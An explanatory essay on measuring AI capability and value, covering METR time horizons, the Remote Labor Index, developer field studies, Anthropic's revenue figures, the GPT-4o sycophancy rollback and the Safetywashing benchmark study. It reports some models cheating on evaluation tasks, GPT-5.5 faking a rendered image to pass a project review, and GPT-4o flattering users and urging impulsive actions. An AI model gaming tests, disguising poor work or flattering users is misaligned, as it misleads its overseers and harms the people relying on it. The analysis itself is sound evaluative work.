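METR, the independent evaluator, measures models by the length of the tasks they can complete. Its time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, at which a model succeeds at a given rate, usually 50%. METR tests a model on tasks of many different lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

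*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the 50% horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model reaches 80% success only on tasks a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. A model with a 12-hour horizon would then be right four times in five on three-hour tasks. Many employers would care more about the second figure.

METR's January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, estimated time horizons of 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which were released nine months apart. In May, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't give reliable figures above that. The estimate depends on tasks that a model sometimes fails. When a model passes almost everything, only a few very long tasks are left to determine its horizon, so one or two results can move the estimate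 by hours. Estimates also depend on the statistical method, and a correction in March lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%.

Cheating makes time horizons harder to interpret, because a model that cheats often can have a long or short horizon depending on whether the evaluator counts runs where it cheated as successes. METR caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

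### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring whether a customer would pay for an AI's work. It contains 240 projects, most bought from Upwork freelancers who had already done the work for clients. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files and the freelancer's finished product. Three evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's version is judged acceptable.

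At launch in October 2025, the best system passed only six projects, or 2.5%. The failures were often basic. Of the work the AI systems submitted, 36% was incomplete and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. One system delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

In these first results, scores also tracked the dollar value of completed projects only loosely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 each completed five projects, but Sonnet's were worth $1,280 and Grok's $858. GPT-5 completed four, worth $1,180, so it ranked below Grok by score but above it by value. With so few successes, all of these rankings could easily be due to luck.

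The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had completed 15.8% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index by mid-2026. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed around a fifth in October. Scale AI's leaderboard, *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no margins of error, but the 95% margin for 15.8% of 240 projects is about 4.6 points either way, so the improvement since 2025 is far too large to be due to chance.

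But some of the rise came from changes in the test conditions. According to Brand and Burnham, systems in the first evaluations had one hour per project and little of the right software. CAIS now allows up to 24 hours, supplies more than 30 professional applications and has a second AI agent criticise the work before submission. It also raised the spending limit to $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5, whose tokens cost more. Better conditions can't explain most of the rise, though, because Claude Opus 4.5 already had more time and better software and still scored about 4%.

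The $150 limit also matters because the median project in the index cost the client $200. A project that used the whole budget would save a typical client at most $50, before counting the client's time spent checking the work. A high automation rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean a large saving, though not every project reaches the limit and computing prices may fall.

Human judges are still necessary. CAIS tuned an automated judge to match human ratings of older models, then tried it on two new ones. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. For one architectural project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a good-looking picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the 3D file to see that the actual 3D model was crude. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can help compare them, but its scores greatly overstated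 how much of the work they could do.

The human ratings are also open to doubt. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but two people who each passed 2.5% of the projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore weak evidence that the evaluators can recognise good work. The researchers reduced the risk of mistaken ratings by auditing every product the evaluators had marked as a success. They also expect agreement to fall as the AI products become more complex.

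The index can also understate how useful a model is. A project that is nine-tenths finished counts as a failure, even if a freelancer could complete it in an hour. The index also includes little text-based office work, which models do better. But it leaves out tutoring, teamwork and other jobs that involve talking to the client, so a perfect score wouldn't mean that AI could do all remote work.

CAIS also tried to calculate time horizons from these projects, but METR's method didn't fit because the models' success rates did not fall as the human working time rose. Current models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail to transcribe music that a skilled musician could write down quickly. A horizon measured on software tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how long a design or music project a model can handle.

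### What happened in real workplaces

In early 2025, METR tested how AI affects real work. Sixteen experienced developers completed 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards they still believed it had made them about 20% faster, so a survey of these developers would have shown a speedup instead of a slowdown.

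The result applied to skilled developers working on familiar code with the tools of early 2025, mostly versions of Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. In a follow-up published in February 2026, METR estimated that developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, although both estimates were also compatible with no effect. METR considered these figures unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI and held back the tasks for which they most wanted it, which would make the estimated benefit too small.

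Faster individual work can create queues elsewhere. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, follows 802 developers at a company that had introduced a "2x" mandate for AI-assisted work. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5 times. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. If the company had 100 pull requests a month at the start, the number without human review would have risen from about 11 a month to about 99.

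AI reviewers covered much of the gap, and the share of pull requests they reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company merged AI-written changes as often as others, which suggests either that they were acceptable or that its checks had loosened. After allowing for size and author, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from first human review to approval. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a similar finding from 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. The extra review is modest for each change, but it adds up because a team now has three times as many changes.

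*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) shows the gap between activity and output most clearly. It matched records of AI use to the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and compared developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who had not. Commits, the saved changes that developers make as they work, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code, by 140% once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180% with autonomous agents. Software releases rose by only about 30%. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total usage did not rise.

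Demirer and colleagues explain this by a weak link in the chain: people still have to decide what to build, check it and release it. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that more of one makes up poorly for a lack of the other. A standard production function shows how strong this effect is. With equal weights on the two inputs (an assumption made here for simplicity), output is

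*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the AI's contribution and *H* is human effort. If *A* rises by 180% and *H* stays the same, output rises by about 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI would raise it by only 26%. This is a simplified version of their argument, and it would stop applying if AI took over the human part too.

Daniotti and colleagues (2026) find a smaller effect on activity. In *Who is using AI to code?*, they estimate that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States and has raised developers' quarterly code contributions by 3.6%. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because Daniotti and colleagues estimated the effect of AI-written code in general, while Demirer and colleagues studied people who had adopted particular tools. But neither commits nor code contributions measure benefit well. App usage is also imperfect, since it misses internal software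 and improvements to existing apps that don't attract more users.

### How checking can cancel out a high score

A model can score 80% and save no time. In an invented example, a programmer has 100 tasks that would each take her an hour by hand, or 100 hours in total. She gives them all to a model, which gets 80 right. She spends 10 minutes instructing it on each task and 30 minutes checking each result. She catches 16 of the 20 failures. Each takes her 75 minutes to repair, longer than doing the task herself, because she first has to work out what the model did. The other four failures reach customers, and each later takes up 200 minutes of her time.

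| Invented example: where the time goes | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Instructing the model | 100 × 10 minutes | 16.7 |
| Checking the results | 100 × 30 minutes | 50.0 |
| Repairing the failures she catches | 16 × 75 minutes | 20.0 |
| Dealing with the failures she misses | 4 × 200 minutes | 13.3 |
| Total with the model | | 100.0 |
| Total by hand | | 100.0 |

The benchmark reports only the 80%. It omits how long the tasks take by hand, how long she spends on instructions and checks, how many failures she notices, and how serious each failure is. It also omits the model's price, which would leave her slightly worse off.

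If a new model scores 90% and she still catches four-fifths of its failures, she saves 16.7 hours. If the model stays at 80% but shows its work more clearly, so checking takes 15 minutes, she saves 25 hours. In this example, easier checking saves more time than ten more points on the benchmark, but the benchmark table published at a model's launch would not show this.

The example is unfavourable to AI in one respect, because few people hand over every task, including those the model does badly. A programmer who knows the model's weaknesses can give it the 60 or 70 tasks it handles best and do the others herself. She may also use it for jobs she would otherwise never have done, and comparing times on a fixed list of tasks would miss that benefit.

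### Errors in both directions

People can easily read too much into these scores. In October, AI could complete only about one in five of the projects in the Remote Labor Index unassisted, so Hinchcliffe's (2026) statement in *The Looming Labor Cliff* that AI is now "completing entire remote-work projects unassisted" is true, but only for a minority of those projects. Brand and Burnham are more careful. They expect higher scores to mean more useful assistants for separate tasks, but argue that even perfect scores on all three tests would not show that AI could replace whole jobs. The field studies support their caution, at least for software, where coding activity has grown several times faster than releases.

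Sceptics have made the opposite mistake. The United Nations University's *Beyond the Hype* presented the first Remote Labor Index results, a failure rate of about 97%, as proof that AI was struggling with real work. The figure was accurate, but the success rate rose about eightfold within a year. People who still cite METR's first trial as evidence about today's tools make the same mistake, since METR's follow-up no longer found a slowdown.

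When a test accepts only finished, professional work, a model can improve a great deal before its score rises, which helps explain why progress on such tests can surprise people. The first Remote Labor Index results showed a sign of this. Mazeika and colleagues had evaluators compare the AI models' work, and newer models generally did better even though almost all of their projects failed. The pass rate alone would not have shown this improvement. The score can't keep rising at the same pace, because another eightfold increase would take it past 100%, and nobody knows how hard the remaining projects are.

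The two errors matter to different people. A company deciding whether to buy a model this month should give more weight to field studies or, better, run its own trial that includes the time staff spend checking the model's work. Someone planning safety work for models due in a year or two should give more weight to the trend on realistic tasks, since studies of last year's tools would probably lead them to prepare for models that are too weak. Unreliability also limits business use more than it protects the public. An office using a model with a 20% success rate has to find and fix the 80% of tasks the model gets wrong, but a criminal who can easily try again may need only one success.

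## What do user numbers, revenue and user approval reveal?

Usage figures come from people who use a model for their own purposes, so nobody has to guess which tasks matter to them. But the figures are only indirect evidence of how much good the model does, and they mostly don't measure harm to people other than the user. Each figure also depends on a formula that leaves something out.

### Users and tokens

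Weekly users are the accounts that use a product at least once in seven days. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Someone who asks for one recipe counts as much as someone who works with ChatGPT all day. The count also doesn't distinguish people who return because the first answer was good from those who return because it was wrong.

Customer numbers have a similar problem, because they count large and small customers equally. By the end of September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous 12 months. Together they spent $26.1 billion, or 74% of Anthropic's revenue for the period, according to the research firm Sacra. About 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. On average, each large customer spent roughly $2.2 million and each small one roughly $230. If ten million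 average small customers left, Anthropic would lose a quarter of its customers but less than 7% of its revenue.

Token counts measure how much text a model processes, usually both what customers send and what the model writes. They help with planning computing capacity, because more tokens generally need more computing. They are a poor measure of usefulness, since an agent that rereads the same files at every step uses far more tokens than one that remembers them. When better settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3, its output fell sharply, which would have looked like a steep drop in demand if judged by token counts alone.

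### Run-rate revenue

Run-rate revenue is the revenue of a recent short period scaled up to a year. Willison quotes a Reuters Breakingviews column that gives Anthropic's formula, on the word of one unnamed person. In symbols, it is

*R* = 13*C* + 12*S*

where *C* is the last 28 days of sales to customers who pay by consumption, and *S* is one month of subscription revenue. Thirteen periods of 28 days make 364 days, so the formula assumes that the last four weeks of sales will repeat for a year. If a customer spends $10 million on a one-off project in those weeks, the project adds $130 million to the run rate, even if the customer never buys anything again.

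Outsiders got better figures on 26 October 2026, when Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a prospectus for its stock market listing, with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026, including $11.56 billion for the second quarter, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*. It left the run-rate figure blank. An amended filing a week later added third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*.

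Anthropic's second-quarter revenue multiplied by four is about $46 billion. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives a close figure, a run rate of $47 billion in late May. Anthropic had not earned $46 billion in any 12-month period. The figure is a projection that will prove correct only if revenue over the next four quarters averages the second quarter's level.

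| Measure of Anthropic's revenue | Amount | Earned or projected? |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar year 2025 | $4.6 billion | Earned |
| Run rate at the end of 2025 | $9 billion | Projected |
| 12 months to September 2026 | About $35 billion | Earned |
| Second quarter of 2026 × 4 | $46 billion | Projected |
| Third quarter of 2026 × 4 | $68 billion | Projected |

A run rate can understate revenue as well as overstate it. Anthropic's $9 billion run rate at the end of 2025 was about twice its revenue for that year, but the company took in $33.24 billion in the next nine months. The $46 billion projection may also turn out too low. After the third quarter, Anthropic needed only about $9.8 billion in each of the next three quarters to reach it, 42% less than its third-quarter revenue.

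A fall of that size is possible, though. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that five customers supplied roughly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers can cut or cancel their spending at any time. Revenue growth had already slowed from about 145% between the first and second quarters to 47% between the second and third. Anthropic says in the prospectus, "We do not expect our revenue will continue to grow at comparable rates".

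How expensive a company looks to investors depends on how its revenue is measured. At the offer price of $83 a share, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting all the shares it may have to issue, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is more than 40 times its revenue over the previous 12 months, but 22 times its third-quarter revenue multiplied by four. An investor who thinks the recent growth will last has a reason to prefer the second ratio.

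Run rates can also affect customer counts. In its September 2025 funding announcement, Anthropic (2025) defined a large account as a customer with over $100,000 in run-rate revenue. If the formula above applied then, a customer could qualify by spending about $7,700 in four weeks. In the prospectus, Anthropic uses a much stricter test and counts only customers that have brought in $100,000 over 12 months.

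### Net revenue retention

Net revenue retention compares what existing customers spend now with what the same customers spent a year earlier:

*N* = (current revenue from last year's customers) / (last year's revenue from those customers)

Customers who have left count as zero in the numerator, and new customers don't count at all. A figure above 100% means that increases in spending have more than made up for cuts and departures. Anthropic reported about 900% at the end of September. The cloud data company Snowflake had about 150% when it went public, according to Protos' *Anthropic outranks most IPOs in history*. Analysts had expected much less from Anthropic, with PitchBook (2026) estimating its retention at 140% in June, and at most 170%.

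An average this high can hide a lot of unhappy customers. Suppose ten customers each paid $100 last year, nine have since left, and the tenth now pays $9,000. Retention is 900%, the same as if all ten had stayed and now paid $900 each. The newsletter writer OnlyCFO, in *Anthropic's S-1*, cites the 900% as a reminder to use medians instead of averages. The median would be zero in the first case and 900% in the second.

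Anthropic's definition also tends to raise the result. It includes any customer that paid at least $1 in the same quarter of the previous year, so a company that spent $50 on a trial and now spends $500,000 adds a lot to the numerator and almost nothing to the denominator. It excludes Pro and Max subscribers, whose spending can't easily grow ninefold. Protos complains that outsiders may therefore never learn how many of them leave.

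Still, the definition can't explain most of the growth. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was up 1,206% on the year before, and puts its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 at about $1.38 billion. If the 900% compares that quarter with the same one in 2026, existing customers accounted for up to $12.4 billion of the latest quarter's $16.96 billion. Customers who had already tried Claude evidently spent billions more on it. The figure doesn't show why, or whether they got their money's worth.

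### What revenue leaves out

Revenue doesn't account for costs. Anthropic took in $5.4 billion more in the third quarter than in the second, but went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company's net loss, however, makes the business look less profitable than it was. Of the $80.7 billion it lost in the first half of the year, $72.4 billion came from accounting changes, mainly because notes that convert into shares became more valuable as Anthropic did.

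Reported revenue also depends on how a company records sales through middlemen. Suppose a customer buys $100 of Claude through a cloud provider, which keeps $20. Anthropic could report revenue of $100 and an expense of $20, or just revenue of $80. Futurum Group notes that Anthropic uses the first method, called gross accounting, which makes its revenue look larger relative to companies that use the second. About 47% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came through Amazon's and Google's platforms, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата*, a Bulgarian report citing Reuters. If those platforms kept a hypothetical 20%, gross accounting would make total revenue look about 10% larger. That would affect a comparison with a rival but not the trend in Anthropic's own sales.

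Customers also tend to pay for the newest models. OnlyCFO reports that models released in the previous six months brought in over 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. High revenue this quarter is therefore better evidence about the current models than about the next ones, which Anthropic has to keep developing at great expense.

### Tokenmaxxing

Some companies have treated the number of tokens an employee uses as a sign of productivity. This encourages staff to use as many as they can, a practice known as tokenmaxxing. In the best-known case, *The Information* reported in April 2026 that a Meta employee had built an internal leaderboard, nicknamed Claudeonomics, which ranked colleagues by token use and gave the heaviest users titles such as "Token Legend". Staff had used about 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, and some reportedly left agents running for hours to raise their totals. The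 leaderboard came down within days of the report.

At an assumed average price of $1 per million tokens, 60 trillion tokens would cost $60 million. Much of that may have paid for useful work, and no published figures show how much was waste. But the case shows that an employee can easily raise the token count by asking an agent to read the same program again, which takes none of the skill needed to write a better one.

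A leaderboard of this kind may help early on, when many employees have never tried the tools and learn something from any use. The benefit shrinks once most people know what the tools can do, but the leaderboard still rewards waste. A manager could instead track finished projects and how many tokens each one used, though this takes longer than counting tokens alone.

Tokenmaxxing also distorts the developer's figures. A company that rewards staff for using tokens usually pays for those tokens, so the waste adds to the developer's revenue and net revenue retention. Nobody has published an estimate of how much of Anthropic's 900% came from this waste. Budget pressure should limit tokenmaxxing, and Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described the risk that business customers would rebel against the cost.

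Code volume has much the same weakness as token volume. According to Mint, Anthropic says its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Since developers who use AI produce many more code changes but only slightly more software releases, the 45-fold rise probably far overstates the gain in useful work.

### Do users benefit?

One test of AI's value to businesses is whether profits rise with use. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. But the share reporting any effect on earnings before interest and tax stayed at 37%.

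There are several possible explanations, and not all of them mean that the agents are useless. Firms that introduced agents recently may still be paying to set them up. The firms in the 37% may be gaining more than before, which a yes-or-no question wouldn't show. Competition may also force firms to pass the savings on to customers as lower prices, so that society benefits but profits don't change. OnlyCFO's less charitable explanation is that spending on AI has grown quickly at companies whose growth and costs have mostly not improved. That is one writer's impression, but it fits the survey.

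Profits also don't measure what people gain from using AI in their own lives, often for free. Consumer surplus is the difference between what something is worth to a buyer and what the buyer pays. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimate it through choice experiments, in which they offer each participant a randomly chosen sum to give up a service for a month. If few people accept $10, half accept $50 and nearly everyone accepts $500, the researchers can use those shares to plot a demand curve and calculate what access is worth. In a 2019 study of Facebook and other online services, *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Felix Eggers held some participants to their choice and paid those who had chosen the money, which gave people a reason to answer honestly.

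Collis and Brynjolfsson applied this approach to AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). American users wanted an average of $98 to go without generative AI for a month. Across about 82 million users, that comes to roughly $97 billion a year, far more than American consumers were paying for the tools.

The estimate probably overstates what people would pay. People usually demand more to give something up than they would spend to get it, so a student who wants $98 to give up ChatGPT may refuse to pay $20 for a subscription. A few participants who ask for very large sums can also raise the average. The method also counts only the user's own gain. If a student uses ChatGPT to cheat, it counts the time saved as a benefit but leaves out the harm to classmates and future employers.

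People can also misjudge what is good for them. In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid a random group of Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. Those who left were slightly happier than those who stayed, and afterwards they wanted less money to leave again (*The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, 2020). The experiment shows that someone can put a high price on a service and still be better off without it. Chatbots may be different, because many people use them to get work done.

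### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Developers can also ask users whether they like an answer, then train the model on the replies. OpenAI did this with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and produced a model that flattered people. OpenAI described what went wrong in two posts. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is unusually candid.

ChatGPT users can rate an answer with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a set of reward signals scores the model's answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the user ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering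 or agreeing with users at the expense of honesty).

A made-up example shows how user ratings can outweigh the main signal. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the user ratings have weight *w* and the main signal has weight 1 − *w*, the honest answer's total is 0.8 − 0.3*w* and the flattering one's is 0.6 + 0.3*w*. The flattering answer wins once *w* is more than a third, even though the main signal still scores the honest answer higher. OpenAI has not published the weights it used.

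The update then went through OpenAI's usual checks before release. Its offline evaluations, which OpenAI treats as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users", generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and behaviour with those of other users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but did not require models to pass a sycophancy test before release.

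OpenAI had only the testers' impressions as grounds for holding back the update, and released it because the users who had tried it liked it. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear to OpenAI that the model was not behaving as it should. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

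In its first post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the second, it said the release was "the wrong call" and changed its rules so that problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality could block a release, even if A/B tests looked good and the evidence of a problem was only qualitative. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some versions early and explain even small updates publicly.

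By OpenAI's own account, it relied on approval figures that were misleading. The case also bears on safety investment. OpenAI considered a delay and decided against it because the results were favourable, but in the longer term the failure led it to add safety checks.

The A/B tests might have missed a serious problem even if users had been good judges of flattery. If an update made answers slightly more pleasant for 999 of every 1,000 users and badly harmed the other one, average approval would rise. With 500 million weekly users, that update would harm 500,000 people. Some of them might even give it a thumbs-up, because a person having a delusion may well welcome a model that agrees.

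### What is documented and what is alleged

In November 2025, Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the *New York Times* reported in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that users given the new version in the A/B tests were more likely to come back to ChatGPT daily. They drew on interviews with current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI had listed "usage patterns" among the things it measures but had not been more specific. If the report is right, the figure that favoured the update partly measured habit, which flattery can strengthen without helping anyone.

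In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates that in a given week about 0.07% of ChatGPT users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by then, so these percentages come to about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused the distress, since any group that large will include many people who are unwell, and they date from six months after OpenAI withdrew the update. But they do show how many people a small change in the model's behaviour could affect.

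| Claim | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, and this probably added to its sycophancy | Documented, though OpenAI calls it an early assessment | OpenAI |
| OpenAI released the update despite testers' doubts, because users liked it | Documented | OpenAI |
| Users of the update came back more often | Reported | *New York Times*, from employees |
| More than a million users a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent | OpenAI's estimate, with no cause established | OpenAI |
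| GPT-4o's sycophancy contributed to users' deaths | Alleged | Lawsuits against OpenAI |

The lawsuits in the last row include seven that families and users filed in California in November 2025. They concern GPT-4o in general, which people had used for about a year before the April update and continued to use for months after it. The update was fully live for only about three days before OpenAI began to withdraw it. Evidence about those days can't settle whether the model harmed someone at another time, and any such harm isn't evidence that the April A/B tests were to blame.

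### The case for usage figures

Usage figures reflect faults that tests miss. The AI newsletter Interconnects observed that many programmers considered Claude 3.7 worse than the preceding version of Claude 3.5 because it made things up and behaved oddly. A programmer notices such faults after a week of work, even if no benchmark measures them. When customers can switch models easily, as they can on Vercel's gateway, their combined choices show what thousands of them found in their own work.

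Anthropic's slower revenue growth in the third quarter may have reflected a weakness in its models that a leading benchmark did not. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz links the slowdown to a rough patch in the models' practical quality and says that people disliked Opus 4.7, 4.8 and 5. Opus 5 had set a record on ARC-AGI-3 in July. Mowshowitz also mentions problems with data retention on Anthropic's Fable models and claims that demand dips in the summer, so quality may explain only part of the slowdown.

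Paying customers also give developers a commercial reason to do some kinds of safety work, especially on faults that customers can see and that cost them money. A bank that loses money whenever a model invents a figure will pay more for a model that does so less often. The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that customers could move to cheaper or open-source models. Anthropic therefore has to offer something those models lack, and reliability is an obvious candidate.

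Even in the GPT-4o case, users helped to expose the problem within two days of the full release, after OpenAI's small trial had missed it. OpenAI lacked a way to hear their complaints before it released the model to everyone. A longer trial that recorded written comments as well as thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings might have provided one, and OpenAI's plan for early testing by volunteers is a step in that direction.

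The argument is weaker when the customer benefits and someone else is harmed. Mint reports that Anthropic estimates between 5% and 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. On revenue of $33.24 billion for nine months, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. According to Mint, these customers probably include rival developers training their own models on Claude's answers. Their spending revealed a preference too, but if Anthropic had caught and blocked them all, its usage figures would have been lower.

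## Do safety benchmark scores measure safety?

A safety benchmark is a set of tasks on which a better score should mean a safer model. But a developer can raise some of these scores by training a larger model, without doing any work on safety. Presenting a gain in general capability as a gain in safety is called safetywashing, and some benchmarks make it much easier than others.

### How to test a safety benchmark

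In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how strongly scores on each safety benchmark correlate with general capability. They began with a table of scores for 26 chat models, one per row, on twelve capability tests, one per column. The tests covered subjects such as school mathematics, medicine and common sense. Because the tests differ in difficulty and in how far they spread models apart, the researchers rescaled each column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

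They then used principal component analysis to reduce the twelve columns to one. If *b*ᵢⱼ is model *i*'s rescaled score on test *j*, the model's capability score is

*c*ᵢ = *w*₁*b*ᵢ₁ + *w*₂*b*ᵢ₂ + … + *w*₁₂*b*ᵢ₁₂

The method sets the weights *w*, whose squares add up to 1, so that the capability scores differ as much as possible between models. This single score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results, so a model that did well on one test usually did well on most of the others. Mixtral 8x22B, large for its time, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

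Finally, the researchers ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose a safety benchmark puts five models in almost the same order as capability does, but swaps the top two and the bottom two. Four models are then one place out, so Σ*d*² is 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Identical rankings would give 100%, and exactly opposite ones −100%.

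Ren and colleagues consider a correlation below 40% low. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. When the researchers replaced the capability score with the computing power used in training, they mostly got similar figures.

### Results by type of benchmark

| What the benchmark is meant to measure | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
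| Knowledge of ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| | Arena | 62.1% |
| Supervising models that know more than people do | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Coping with tricky or altered text | ANLI | 81.5% |
| | AdvGLUE | 65.5% |
| Treating social groups fairly | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% |
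| Resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safeguards) | Three types of attack | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Behaving ethically in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not echoing the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | WMDP, three subjects | −81.1% to −87.5% |

A negative figure means that more capable models scored worse on safety. The researchers found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely follow capability. One of these benchmarks is GPQA, and developers now publish their models' scores on science questions from it as a capability result.

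More capable models know more about ethics, but they did not behave more ethically in the text games, and they were more likely to tell users what those users wanted to hear. A score on an ethics exam is therefore poor evidence of how a model will act. More capable models score worse on the weapons benchmark almost by definition, because it gives higher scores to models that know less, and a model that knows no chemistry scores very well.

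The scoring rule can matter as much as the questions. A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. One common measure, the Brier score, adds the squared calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate, so lower scores are better. A model that gives every answer with 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. A stronger model that gives every answer with 99% confidence and is right 90% of the time is overconfident, but it gets a better score of 0.09² + 0.9 × 0.1, or about 0.10. Across chat models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had only a 20.1% correlation.

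BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, has two kinds of questions that measure very different things. The first kind leaves out the information needed to answer. For example, a model might read about an old man and a young man and be asked which of them struggled with his phone, when the right answer is that nobody can tell. Questions of the second kind add the missing information, so the model only has to read carefully. Scores on the first kind had a correlation of −37.3% with capability, and scores on the second kind had a correlation of 76.8%.

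Scores on the two kinds of question also cannot correlate closely with each other. If two scores have correlations *a* and *b* with a third, their correlation with each other is at most *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)). For BBQ, that limit is about 31%, assuming the same models were tested on both parts. A developer that reports the second part as a bias score is therefore mostly reporting reading comprehension. Ren and colleagues say that Google DeepMind has done this, although BBQ's creators included those questions only for comparison.

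### What the correlations can show

The figures come from only 26 models that are now old, such as Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3. With so few models, Arena's correlation of 62% has a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 81%, and Discrim-Eval's correlation of 33% has one of about −6% to 64%. The 40% cut-off therefore doesn't reliably separate those two benchmarks. The gap between ETHICS and the sycophancy test is much too large to be due to chance.

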